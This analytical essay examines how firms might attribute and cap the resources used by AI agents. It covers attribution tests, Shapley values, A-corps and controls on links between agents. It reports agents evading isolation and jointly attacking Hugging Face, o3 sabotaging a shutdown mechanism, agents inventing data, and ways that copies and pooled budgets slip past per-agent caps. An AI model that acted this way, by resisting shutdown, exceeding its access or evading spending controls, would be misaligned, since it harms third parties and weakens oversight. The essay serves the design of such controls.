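| Test | A use of resources counts as the agent's if |
|---|---|
| Payment | the charge goes to an account that the operator opened to the agent |
| Authority | it falls within the permission that the operator gave the agent |
| Control | the agent could have directed it otherwise |
| Counterfactual | it would not have happened without the agent's output |
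| Aim | the agent acted in order to bring it about |

The cloud job passes all five tests. It ran on an account that the firm had opened to the agent, and the agent had permission to schedule jobs. The agent could have scheduled a smaller job or none at all. Nothing would have run without the agent's instruction, and the agent scheduled the job to get material for the report.

The vendor's $70 passes only the counterfactual test. The vendor wouldn't have run its own AI agent on this job without the order, but it paid for the compute itself, and the firm had no authority over the vendor's machines to delegate. The report-writing agent could have cancelled the order but could not have told the vendor how to carry it out. It also wasn't aiming for the vendor to spend $70, because its plan would have worked equally well if the vendor had used $5 of compute.

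The colleague's $210 passes the counterfactual test if she would otherwise have spent the afternoon on something else. It fails the payment test because the agent can't draw on her salary or her card, the authority test because permission to send email doesn't include permission to assign work, and the control test because she could have said no. Under the aim test, the $150 for her time counts, since the email asked for her help, but the $60 dataset counts only if the email asked for data too.

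| Test | Cloud job ($25) | Vendor's compute ($70) | Colleague ($210) | Total with the scaffold's $95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | $120 |
| Authority | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | $120 |
| Control | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | $120 |
| Counterfactual | Counts | Counts | Counts | $400 |
| Aim | Counts | Does not count | $150 counts; $60 depends on the email | $270 or $330 |

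The first three tests give the same result here because the firm gave the agent accounts, permissions and control together. Their results differ when an agent goes beyond what it was given. Suppose the agent finds another department's cloud password in an old file and uses it to run a $40 job. The job doesn't count as the agent's under the payment and authority tests, because nobody opened that account to the agent or permitted the job. It does count under the control test, because the agent chose the job and could have stopped it.

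The authority test works badly for spending caps because it leaves out spending that an agent had no right to do. It can also become circular. If the $100 limit is part of the agent's permission, any charge that would break the cap is unauthorised, so the test leaves it out and no agent can ever break its cap.

The control test has to apply to the moment when the agent acted. Otherwise the agent could stop the $25 from counting as its own by giving up control afterwards, as Armstrong's robot did. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some logicians similarly base responsibility on an agent's ability to see to it that something happens. The report-writing agent could see to it that the cloud job ran, but not that the colleague gave up her afternoon.

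The aim test misses accidents. Retry loops were the most common mechanism in Khan's catalogue of overruns, and presumably none of those agents meant to waste money. A firm can therefore use the test to add spending to the agent's ledger, but not to exclude charges that went through the agent's own accounts. Aim is also hard to establish from a single email, so the firm would need an experiment like those of Kenton and colleagues.

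### Two agents and one colleague

The counterfactual test is the only one that covers all $305 outside the scaffold's ledger. It charges an agent

total spending − what total spending would have been without the agent.

Charging an agent only for spending that would not have happened without it goes wrong when more than one agent asks for the same thing. Suppose the sales team's agent needs the same section for a presentation, and both agents email the colleague on the same morning. Either email alone would have persuaded her. Without the report agent, she would still have spent the $210 because of the sales agent, so the report agent's charge is zero. The sales agent's charge is zero for the same reason, so the $210 she spent at the agents' request appears in neither ledger.

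Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, an essay on dividing credit among people who do good together, uses the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so judged by what would have happened without him, neither made a difference. Sempere also imagines ten people who each publish a copy of the language model GPT-2, where the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully claim that the damage would have happened anyway.

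The spending is instead counted twice if the colleague agrees only because she hears from both agents. Neither email would have worked alone, so each agent is charged the full $210 and the two ledgers add up to $420. In Sempere's version, two donors each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, and each can claim all 15. Dividing every charge by the number of agents would fix this case, but not the earlier one, where both charges are zero.

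The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, handles both cases. Imagine that the agents arrive one at a time, and record how much the spending rises when each one arrives. An agent's share is the average of its increases over every possible order of arrival. As a formula, let v(S) be what the colleague would spend if only the agents in group S emailed her, and let |S| be the number of agents in that group. With n agents in total, the share of agent i is the sum, over every group S that does not contain i, of

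[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is the amount that i then adds. If either email is enough to persuade the colleague, the calculation is short:

| Order of arrival | Report agent adds | Sales agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Report agent, then sales agent | $210 | $0 |
| Sales agent, then report agent | $0 | $210 |
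| Average | $105 | $105 |

If both emails are needed, the second agent to arrive adds the $210 instead of the first, and the averages are still $105.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms, and only the Shapley value satisfies all of them. First, the shares add up to the whole amount, and an agent that never makes a difference gets a share of zero. Second, the shares don't depend on how the agents are labeled, so two agents with the same effect get equal shares. Third, the share of a combined amount is the sum of the shares of its parts, so the firm can divide the colleague's time and her dataset separately, into $75 and $30 for each agent, and still get $105 each.

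The charges also don't depend on who emailed first. If the firm instead charged each agent for what it added at the time, the sales agent could avoid any charge by waiting until the report agent had persuaded the colleague. Similarly, one of Sempere's donors holds back her $1,000 until the other has given, so that she can claim all the credit.

### What the firm would have to know

To calculate these shares, the firm needs the value of v for every group of agents. There are three such groups with two agents and more than a million with twenty. Sempere notes that exact calculation becomes impractical for large numbers of agents, though sampling some of the groups can give a good approximation.

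The harder problem is that the firm observes only one of the groups. Both emails arrived and the colleague did the work, so nobody saw what she would have done after only one email or none, and she could only guess if asked.

The firm also has to decide who shares the cost, which raises the boundary question again. The colleague's agreement was necessary, so the firm could treat her as a party too. The $210 cost then arises only in groups that include her and at least one agent. Sempere works out the same pattern for an organisation with one vacancy and two suitable applicants, where the organisation gets two thirds of the value and each applicant gets a sixth. By the same split, the colleague's share would be $140 and each agent's only $35.

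If ten agents had emailed her and any one could have persuaded her, her share would rise to about $191 and the agents would share the remaining $19. The agents' combined charge would fall as more of them asked, but a cap should not become easier to meet as more agents ask. Leaving her out keeps their combined charge at $210, but each agent would owe only $21, so a $100 cap on each would be unlikely to restrain them.

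Sempere's vaccination example shows the same sensitivity. An Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise this to 35%. If the government is a single party, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is ten bodies that are all necessary, the charity's share drops to 45,454, even though it has done nothing differently.

Shapley shares can also mislead an agent that is deciding what to do. Suppose the colleague has already agreed to the sales agent's request. A further email from the report agent would add no cost, so a $105 charge would discourage a harmless message. The simple counterfactual gives the right answer about whether to send it, while the Shapley value is better for dividing a cost afterward.

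### Could a helper be part of the agent?

The five tests treat the vendor and the colleague as separate from the agent. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* that things outside a person's body can be part of the person's mind. If they are right and the argument carries over to software, some outside costs might count as the agent's because whatever incurs them is part of the agent.

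In Clark and Chalmers's main example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he takes everywhere and uses to record what he learns. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

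Clark and Chalmers also discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks together. Rotating a block 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often rotate a block on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers say nobody would hesitate to call this process thinking if it took place in the head.

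Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary. Not every reference book meets these conditions. To the objection that somebody could steal the notebook, they answer that a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain.

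Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that this argument confuses being connected to a thing with being part of it, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerve cells connected to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. By Clark's reasoning, they say, a rock that someone always carried and trusted implicitly would be part of that person's memory.

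Adams and Aizawa think a process is mental because of the kind of process it is. They propose that it must involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't derive from social convention. On the evidence so far, they think, such processes occur in the brain. Clark answers, in a passage they quote, that a single theory of storing and retrieving information might cover both the notebook and biological memory. Adams and Aizawa reply that a mere possibility doesn't count against the evidence.

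An AI agent's notes file supports Clark and Chalmers's argument more strongly than Otto's notebook does. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that the debate about people concerned aids such as notebooks and calculators, whereas an AI agent may keep its memory and even its selection of actions outside the model. Without the file, the report-writing agent might start each session with no record of the previous one.

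If the agent used one vendor's tool for every report and accepted its results unchecked, Clark and Chalmers' criteria would favour treating the tool as part of the agent and the $70 as the agent's own use. A tool it tried only once would not count as part of the agent, so an agent could keep compute off its ledger by using a new vendor each time. On Adams and Aizawa's view, the tool remains separate however often the agent uses it.

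But neither view settles who should be charged. A firm can charge an agent for using a tool without deciding whether the tool is part of the agent. Similarly, a mathematician's pencil wears down as she uses it, and replacing it is a cost of doing the sums whether or not the pencil is part of her mind.

Clark and Chalmers extend their argument to other people. Someone's partner, secretary or accountant, or the waiter at a favourite restaurant, could hold some of that person's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and ready access. A colleague who answers one email doesn't meet these conditions, but an assistant who does whatever the agent asks, and whose work the agent never checks, might.

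On this view, a person's ability to refuse matters only indirectly, because a helper who often says no isn't reliably available. The most obliging employee would then be the closest to being a component of the software, which is an uncomfortable reason for counting her hours as the agent's. One of Clark's own conditions, as Adams and Aizawa list them, is that the user must accept what the resource supplies without much scrutiny. That would exclude most people, because we don't normally treat the opinions of others that way.

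On Adams and Aizawa's view, the colleague is not part of the agent, however willing she is to help, because she does her thinking for the report in her own brain. A record of what the agent caused could still include the afternoon she spent, because a separate person can act on the agent's email.

### How much money people give when an AI asks

How much agents can raise this way has been hard to judge, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have now measured it directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they compared an AI model with professional fundraisers at getting people to give away real money.

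The study's 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to present concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Each of 2,888 paid survey participants had a text conversation with either a canvasser or Claude, except in the control group, where participants talked with an AI about an unrelated topic. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

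| Conversation partner | Participants | Extra donation per person, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p |

The 14.7p gap had a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave also gave more. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation.

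The stakes were small, and the participants had agreed to take part in online studies. The canvassers had to type to strangers, which is not how most of them work, and they couldn't paste in prepared text. The result still shows that a model can influence what other people do with their money without access to any account, and more effectively than trained people using the same channel. Given these limits, it doesn't show that an agent could persuade a colleague to buy a $60 dataset.

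None of these donations would pass the payment test as Claude's, because the participants gave their own money and were free to keep it. They would pass the aim test, because Claude was instructed to seek them. The control group provides the counterfactual only as an average. It shows that the conversations with Claude raised about £213 per thousand people, but not which participants would have given anyway. A firm could similarly use random assignment to estimate how much staff time its agent's emails take up, but it would get an average per email, not the time a particular colleague spent.

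The earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, on political opinions, suggest that the AI models' advantage comes from writing more and replying faster. The models wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' advantage over coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Limiting how much an agent may write to any one person might therefore reduce its influence. An ordinary token budget would hardly do so, because six messages of 294 words total fewer than 2,000 words.

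Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists "control leakage through persuasion" among the main risks of systems that only advise and leave every action to people. An operator who removes an agent's payment tools but leaves its email account has built such a system.

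### A second ledger for other people's choices

There is a good case for leaving the colleague's $210 off the agent's account. The decision to help was hers. The firm can only estimate the amount, and a wrong estimate might cause a hard cap to stop a useful report. Charging her time to the cap would also give the agent an incentive to refuse useful help. If it had $5 left and she volunteered an hour, it could stay within its cap only by turning her down, even if her hour was the cheapest way to finish the report.

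Leaving her choices out of every record has drawbacks too. It makes a request to a person appear to use no resources, and it depends on her having known what she was agreeing to. If the email wrongly claimed that her manager had approved the work, or if ten other people received the same request, her agreement is weaker evidence that the firm's time was well spent.

The firm could avoid most of these difficulties by keeping a second ledger that it reports but does not cap, like the optional third scope in carbon accounts. The firm's gateway can't record the afternoon the colleague spent, but it can record the email that asked for the work, because the agent sends its email through the firm's systems. Each entry would start with a request, so the test for including spending would be whether the agent aimed at it. The colleague could then add the hours and money she spent and say whether she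 would have done the work anyway.

This ledger also makes Shapley shares unnecessary. If two agents asked for the same work, both records can show the full $210, as long as the entries share a reference and the firm counts the amount once in its total. The firm would need to divide the $210 only if it wanted to charge part of it against each agent's cap.

Staff will forget to fill in the second ledger, and some will suspect that the firm is using it to monitor them. Reporting also doesn't prevent requests, so an agent could email 200 people before anyone read a report. The firm could limit the agent's requests, for example to five a day. The gateway can enforce that limit because it applies to what the agent sends, and recipients can still say yes or no.

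The vendor's $70 needs different treatment because the vendor set its own fee and can raise it if its compute costs too much. The firm therefore has less reason to track the difference, and it may be unable to. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs alone, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. In a shared environment, the rules could require vendors to report the compute they use on each order, but on the open internet the firm could only ask them to report it.

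The argument from free choice applies only to recipients who have a choice. If the agent emails its request to another AI agent that accepts every request, no one decides anything between the email and the spending. The requesting agent can determine what gets spent by deciding what to ask for, so the control test counts that spending as the requesting agent's.

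## Is a group of cooperating agents one agent or many?

The control test works when one agent gives the orders, but in many groups no single agent is in charge. Copies of one agent may divide up a job, or agents with separate tasks may start helping one another. A firm that has capped the resources "the agent" can use then has to decide whether the cap applies to each member or to the whole group.

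If each agent may use at most B, a group of N agents may use N × B. With a cap of $100 per agent, a $2,000 job is too expensive for one agent but not for twenty. A per-agent cap therefore doesn't limit the total unless there are also rules for what counts as one agent and how many there may be. The problem is worse if agents can start copies of themselves, because they then choose N.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 test agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. It also reports that about 700 of them acted together in an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face.

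A cap of B on each agent would still have let the 700 attackers use up to 700 × B between them and do more than one agent could with B. METR found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Individual budgets also influenced who took these risks, because some agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

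### Five ways to count

Suppose two managers at the firm in the invented example each order a market report, and the firm allows $100 "per agent". Both reports use the same model. The first report takes two conversations, one for each half, and the second takes one. A conversation here means one continuing exchange with its own instructions and memory. The work takes two days, and the platform shuts down every instance overnight and starts new ones in the morning, so the three conversations use six instances.

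| What counts as one agent | Number of agents | Total allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All instances with the same model weights (its learned parameters) | 1 | $100 |
| Everything that works for one person | 2 | $200 |
| One conversation | 3 | $300 |
| One running instance | 6 | $600 |
| All instances that share goals | 1 or 2 | $100 or $200 |

If agents are counted by weights, copying one doesn't raise the limit. This method also accounts for the fact that copies tend to fail together. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw in an agent's design can repeat identically in every instance. If a flaw made each instance waste $80, a thousand instances would waste $80,000 without any of them exceeding $100. But like the model boundary, this count would include other customers' use. It would also split a group that mixes models, and OpenAI's July tests ran agents on several models.

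Running instances are easy to log but are also the easiest unit to multiply. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of a model from that of an agent and of a running process. They add that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. Otherwise, two copies can present the same credentials.

A conversation follows the job better because it survives a restart. But an agent can open a second conversation, or someone can branch the first by copying its whole history. If the original had spent $60 of its $100 budget, each branch could claim the remaining $40. Both have the same memory of the work, so neither has a better claim to be the original.

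If the firm counts spending by person, copying an agent doesn't raise the limit, as long as the firm can trace every instance to the person responsible for it. But this method misses cooperation between different people's agents. If the two managers' agents pooled their budgets to buy a $150 dataset, each would stay within its cap.

Counting by shared goals would treat those agents as one for that purchase. This method is the hardest to apply because a firm can see an agent's messages and payments but has to infer its goals.

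### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, opens with a fictional story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults a service built on another company's model, while a cluster of cheap open-source agents probes nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. According to the records, an AI that identified itself as a particular version of the assistant approved one of the connections. Nobody claims that AI, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

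Arbel, Goldstein and Salib ask how many AI actors there are in this story. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen. If the user had set a limit of $10 per agent, the assistant and its copies could have spent a total of $10 or $180, not counting the other systems.

The paper separates the problem of thin identity from that of thick identity. Thin identity means connecting each AI action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Thick identity means dividing AIs into lasting units, each with stable, coherent goals.

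A firm that only wants to bill the right person needs thin identity. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need thick identity as well, because people can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do, and the responsible person may be abroad or unable to pay. They compare a law that reaches only the humans to one that could punish an employer for murders committed by an employee, but never the employee.

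A penalty works only if it falls on something that will change its behaviour as a result. In the paper's illustration, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to things Betty did, and may give Betty all her money so that no court can take it.

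The same reasoning applies to spending limits. If the twins have separate aims, a cap of $100 each works as intended. If they share an aim, Anna can put her $100 into Betty's project, which then gets $200.

With AIs, it is often unclear which of these cases applies. Somebody who copies an agent can copy the weights alone, the weights and instructions, or the entire conversation, and the copies' goals may differ depending on what was copied. Somebody can also replace an agent's weights, instructions and memory one after another, with no clear point at which it becomes a different agent. Agents can exist for anywhere from seconds to years. Similar behavior is not a reliable sign that two instances share a goal.

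Even exact copies of an agent don't necessarily cooperate. They may compete if each copy's goal is to help the user itself, rather than for the user to get help from any of them. *How to Count AIs* cites an experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In the experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It was the only model that resisted less when the instructions told it to allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed. These results suggest that some models treat a copy as a continuation of themselves, but sensitivity to a prompt's wording is weak evidence about goals.

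### Letting ownership draw the boundary

Arbel and colleagues' solution avoids having to find the units in advance. They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run:

1. A person registers an A-corp and appears on the public record as its owner. The A-corp can own money and computing power, make contracts, and sue or be sued.
2. The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager. Whoever holds the key can spend the A-corp's money and sign its contracts.
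3. The manager can issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. One might be able to read network settings, and another to approve purchases of up to $100.
4. Banks and sellers check each token against a public register. A payment above the token's limit fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.
5. The law treats every action taken with a valid token as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp can't blame a stray sub-agent.
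6. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take its money, which leaves the AIs inside it with fewer resources for their goals.

The manager therefore has a reason to be careful about sharing control, because an AI with different goals can legally spend everything on those goals once it has the key. The manager will give broad powers only to AIs it is confident share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest, as a company gives a stock clerk less authority than a co-founder.

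Some managers will misjudge, and Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in those A-corps to race each other to spend the A-corp's money until none is left to pay for computing power. The A-corps that survive will be those whose controlling AIs pursue a coherent set of goals. Each would then be a thickly identified agent, although nobody had to examine the goals of any AI inside it.

The other ways of counting first decide what the agent is and then add up what it uses, whereas this one starts with the resources and defines the agent as whatever can spend them. Copying no longer multiplies the limit. Seventeen tokens worth $100 each would nominally permit $1,700 in spending, but an A-corp that holds $100 and can't borrow or earn more can pay out only $100 in total. A copy that leaves without any money is "unbanked", and sellers of computing power would have little reason to deal with it.

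In this respect, the A-corp's balance works like the single grant behind Zhu and Wang's gateway. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also claim that AIs with access to the same fund will come to form a unit with coherent goals. Nobody has tested this, since no A-corps exist. They have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, and they invite sceptics to try it, but they report no results from it in the paper. They support the claim mainly by comparing A-corps with ordinary companies.

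### Agents with nothing to lose

An AI has an incentive to protect an A-corp's money only if losing the money would set back its goals. If an instance runs for ten minutes and its only goal is to finish its own task, it loses nothing when a court empties the A-corp's account a year later. Short-lived agents have this incentive only if they pursue a goal that others can carry on, such as good service for the user.

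Arbel and colleagues have two partial answers. They expect AIs that care about their A-corp to run it better, so those A-corps will outcompete the others. They also expect managers to give less trusted AIs only narrow tokens. That would protect the A-corp, but the protection comes from the token's spending limit, which works even if the short-lived AI has no incentive at all.

The July agents suggest that short-lived agents can serve a wider group, since some gave up chances on their own tasks to help it. They did this without the shared ownership that is supposed to make cooperation likely, so agents from separate A-corps could presumably form such a group too. The ownership boundary would then divide the group.

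A firm that keeps the fund small to limit spending also weakens the incentive, because the AIs have less to lose. An A-corp with $100 can lose no more than $100, however much harm it does. The paper favours limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they put in, although courts can make them pay more if they gave the A-corp too little money to cover its risks. The owner can also take money out as dividends, so an AI manager can't be sure that its savings will still be there.

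### Resources outside the fund

An A-corp's accounts show what it buys and owns, but not stolen computing power, free credit or favours. According to METR, the July agents ran code on a cloud machine that somebody else had rented. In the report-writing example, the accounts would also omit the colleague's afternoon of work and the dataset charged to her card, because she is a person and needs no token to help.

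Arbel and colleagues would oblige AIs to register before taking economically significant actions, and oblige businesses to check their credentials. Sellers who failed to check could share the liability for any harm. Voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough, in their view:

- The victim of an accident, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, never chose to deal with the AI.
- An AI may present false credentials.
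- Some buyers and sellers want to stay anonymous because their business is illegal.
- Others would prefer not to know who they are dealing with, because checking costs money.

These duties would make it harder for an unregistered agent to buy computing power, but they would do little about resources the agent gets without buying them.

The N × B problem could also return at a higher level, because someone who wants more than one allowance could register more than one A-corp. The paper predicts that the cost of registering and funding each one will discourage this. It also notes that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, but AT&T has no spending cap to escape. If each A-corp may spend $100, an owner with a $2,000 job has a reason to register twenty whenever registration costs less than the extra allowance is worth. The simplest fix is to add up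 the spending of all A-corps with the same owner, which is possible because owners have to be on the public record. The cap would then depend on thin identity, and would fail if owners registered under other people's names.

### How fast selection works

Arbel and colleagues rely on bankruptcy to remove badly run A-corps when incentives fail. They describe what happens "in the long run" and "in equilibrium" but don't estimate how long that would take. By the time an A-corp goes bankrupt, it has spent its money and may already have harmed people. By comparison, the July agents went from the first message on their main message board to a joint attack in about three days.

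Selection may also work against a cap. An A-corp survives by gaining and keeping resources, while a cap is supposed to limit resource use. If two A-corps do the same work and one finds a cheap way to get computing power that its ledger doesn't record, that one will probably do better.

A related objection is that an AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to do serious harm, and that an A-corp would help it gather them. The paper replies that AIs would seek resources anyway, and that A-corps would put those resources where courts can see and seize them. It also argues that a lawful way to earn money would make breaking the law less attractive, and that A-corps that depended on trade would have a reason to resist one that went rogue. This is a reasonable answer about safety in general, but it confirms that the design lets AIs accumulate resources. An owner who wants a cap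 would have to add a limit on everything the A-corp can spend over the whole job, including what it earns. A limit on its balance would miss money already spent, as would a limit on what a single agent holds.

Another objection is that A-corps could come to own much of the economy and leave humans with little power. Arbel and colleagues reply that somebody will get the gains from automation in any case, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that governments can tax and restrict A-corps. Whether governments would do so is a political question that the design of the A-corp doesn't settle. Arbel and colleagues also say they aren't attributing human desires or fears to software. Their argument only requires AIs to behave as if they pursue goals and to change course when the costs change.

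### Limits on the links between agents

Reid and colleagues treat each running instance as a separate agent, even if all the instances share one design, and don't try to merge them into larger units. They look at the links between agents, meaning any channel through which one agent can affect another, such as a message or a shared file. They argue that governance has to cover the whole system because agents that are safe individually can still fail together.

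One of their examples shows how a link can waste resources. In mid-2025, four agents built on models from several companies were organising an event in an experiment called the AI Village. One of them invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A per-agent cap might have ended the search sooner, but it would not have shown that all four were making the same mistake.

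Reid and colleagues suggest controls at the points where agents interact. An agent that delegates work should pass on fewer permissions than it has, and an agent should check that a request is authorised before each sensitive action. Shutting down an agent should also shut down the sub-agents it started. They also propose population and resource caps, which limit how many sub-agents run at once, how often they call outside services and how many resources they use. The caps are meant to limit the damage if sub-agents keep running after the agent in charge has stopped.

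A limit on the number of agents running at once supplies the missing N, but only for one moment. Suppose a platform allows twenty sub-agents at a time and $5 for each, so that any twenty can spend at most $100. If each sub-agent spends its $5 in ten minutes and is then replaced, the platform will run 120 of them in an hour and spend $600. The group therefore still needs a limit on its total consumption.

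Sometimes no one can say which agent caused a result. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable, so only the group as a whole can be held responsible. They still want an identifier for each instance, because in other cases the records show which agent did what. The equivalent for a ledger would be to record spending per instance where possible and set the limit on the group.

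Controls on links work only for links that somebody knows about. The July agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that OpenAI had provided for installing programs. A list of approved connections between agents would not have included it. Reid and colleagues therefore ask organisations to also govern the "substrate", their term for the shared networks, files and other media that make links possible.

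An A-corp's balance limits what a group can buy but does nothing to stop a false belief from spreading through a shared file. Controls on links can slow that spread, but they don't limit the group's total spending. Neither approach limits the total for agents with different owners. If ten firms each give an agent $100 and the agents work together, the group has $1,000, but each firm can see and stop only its own $100. To set a lower limit for the group, the firms would have to agree on a common fund and on who controls payments from it.
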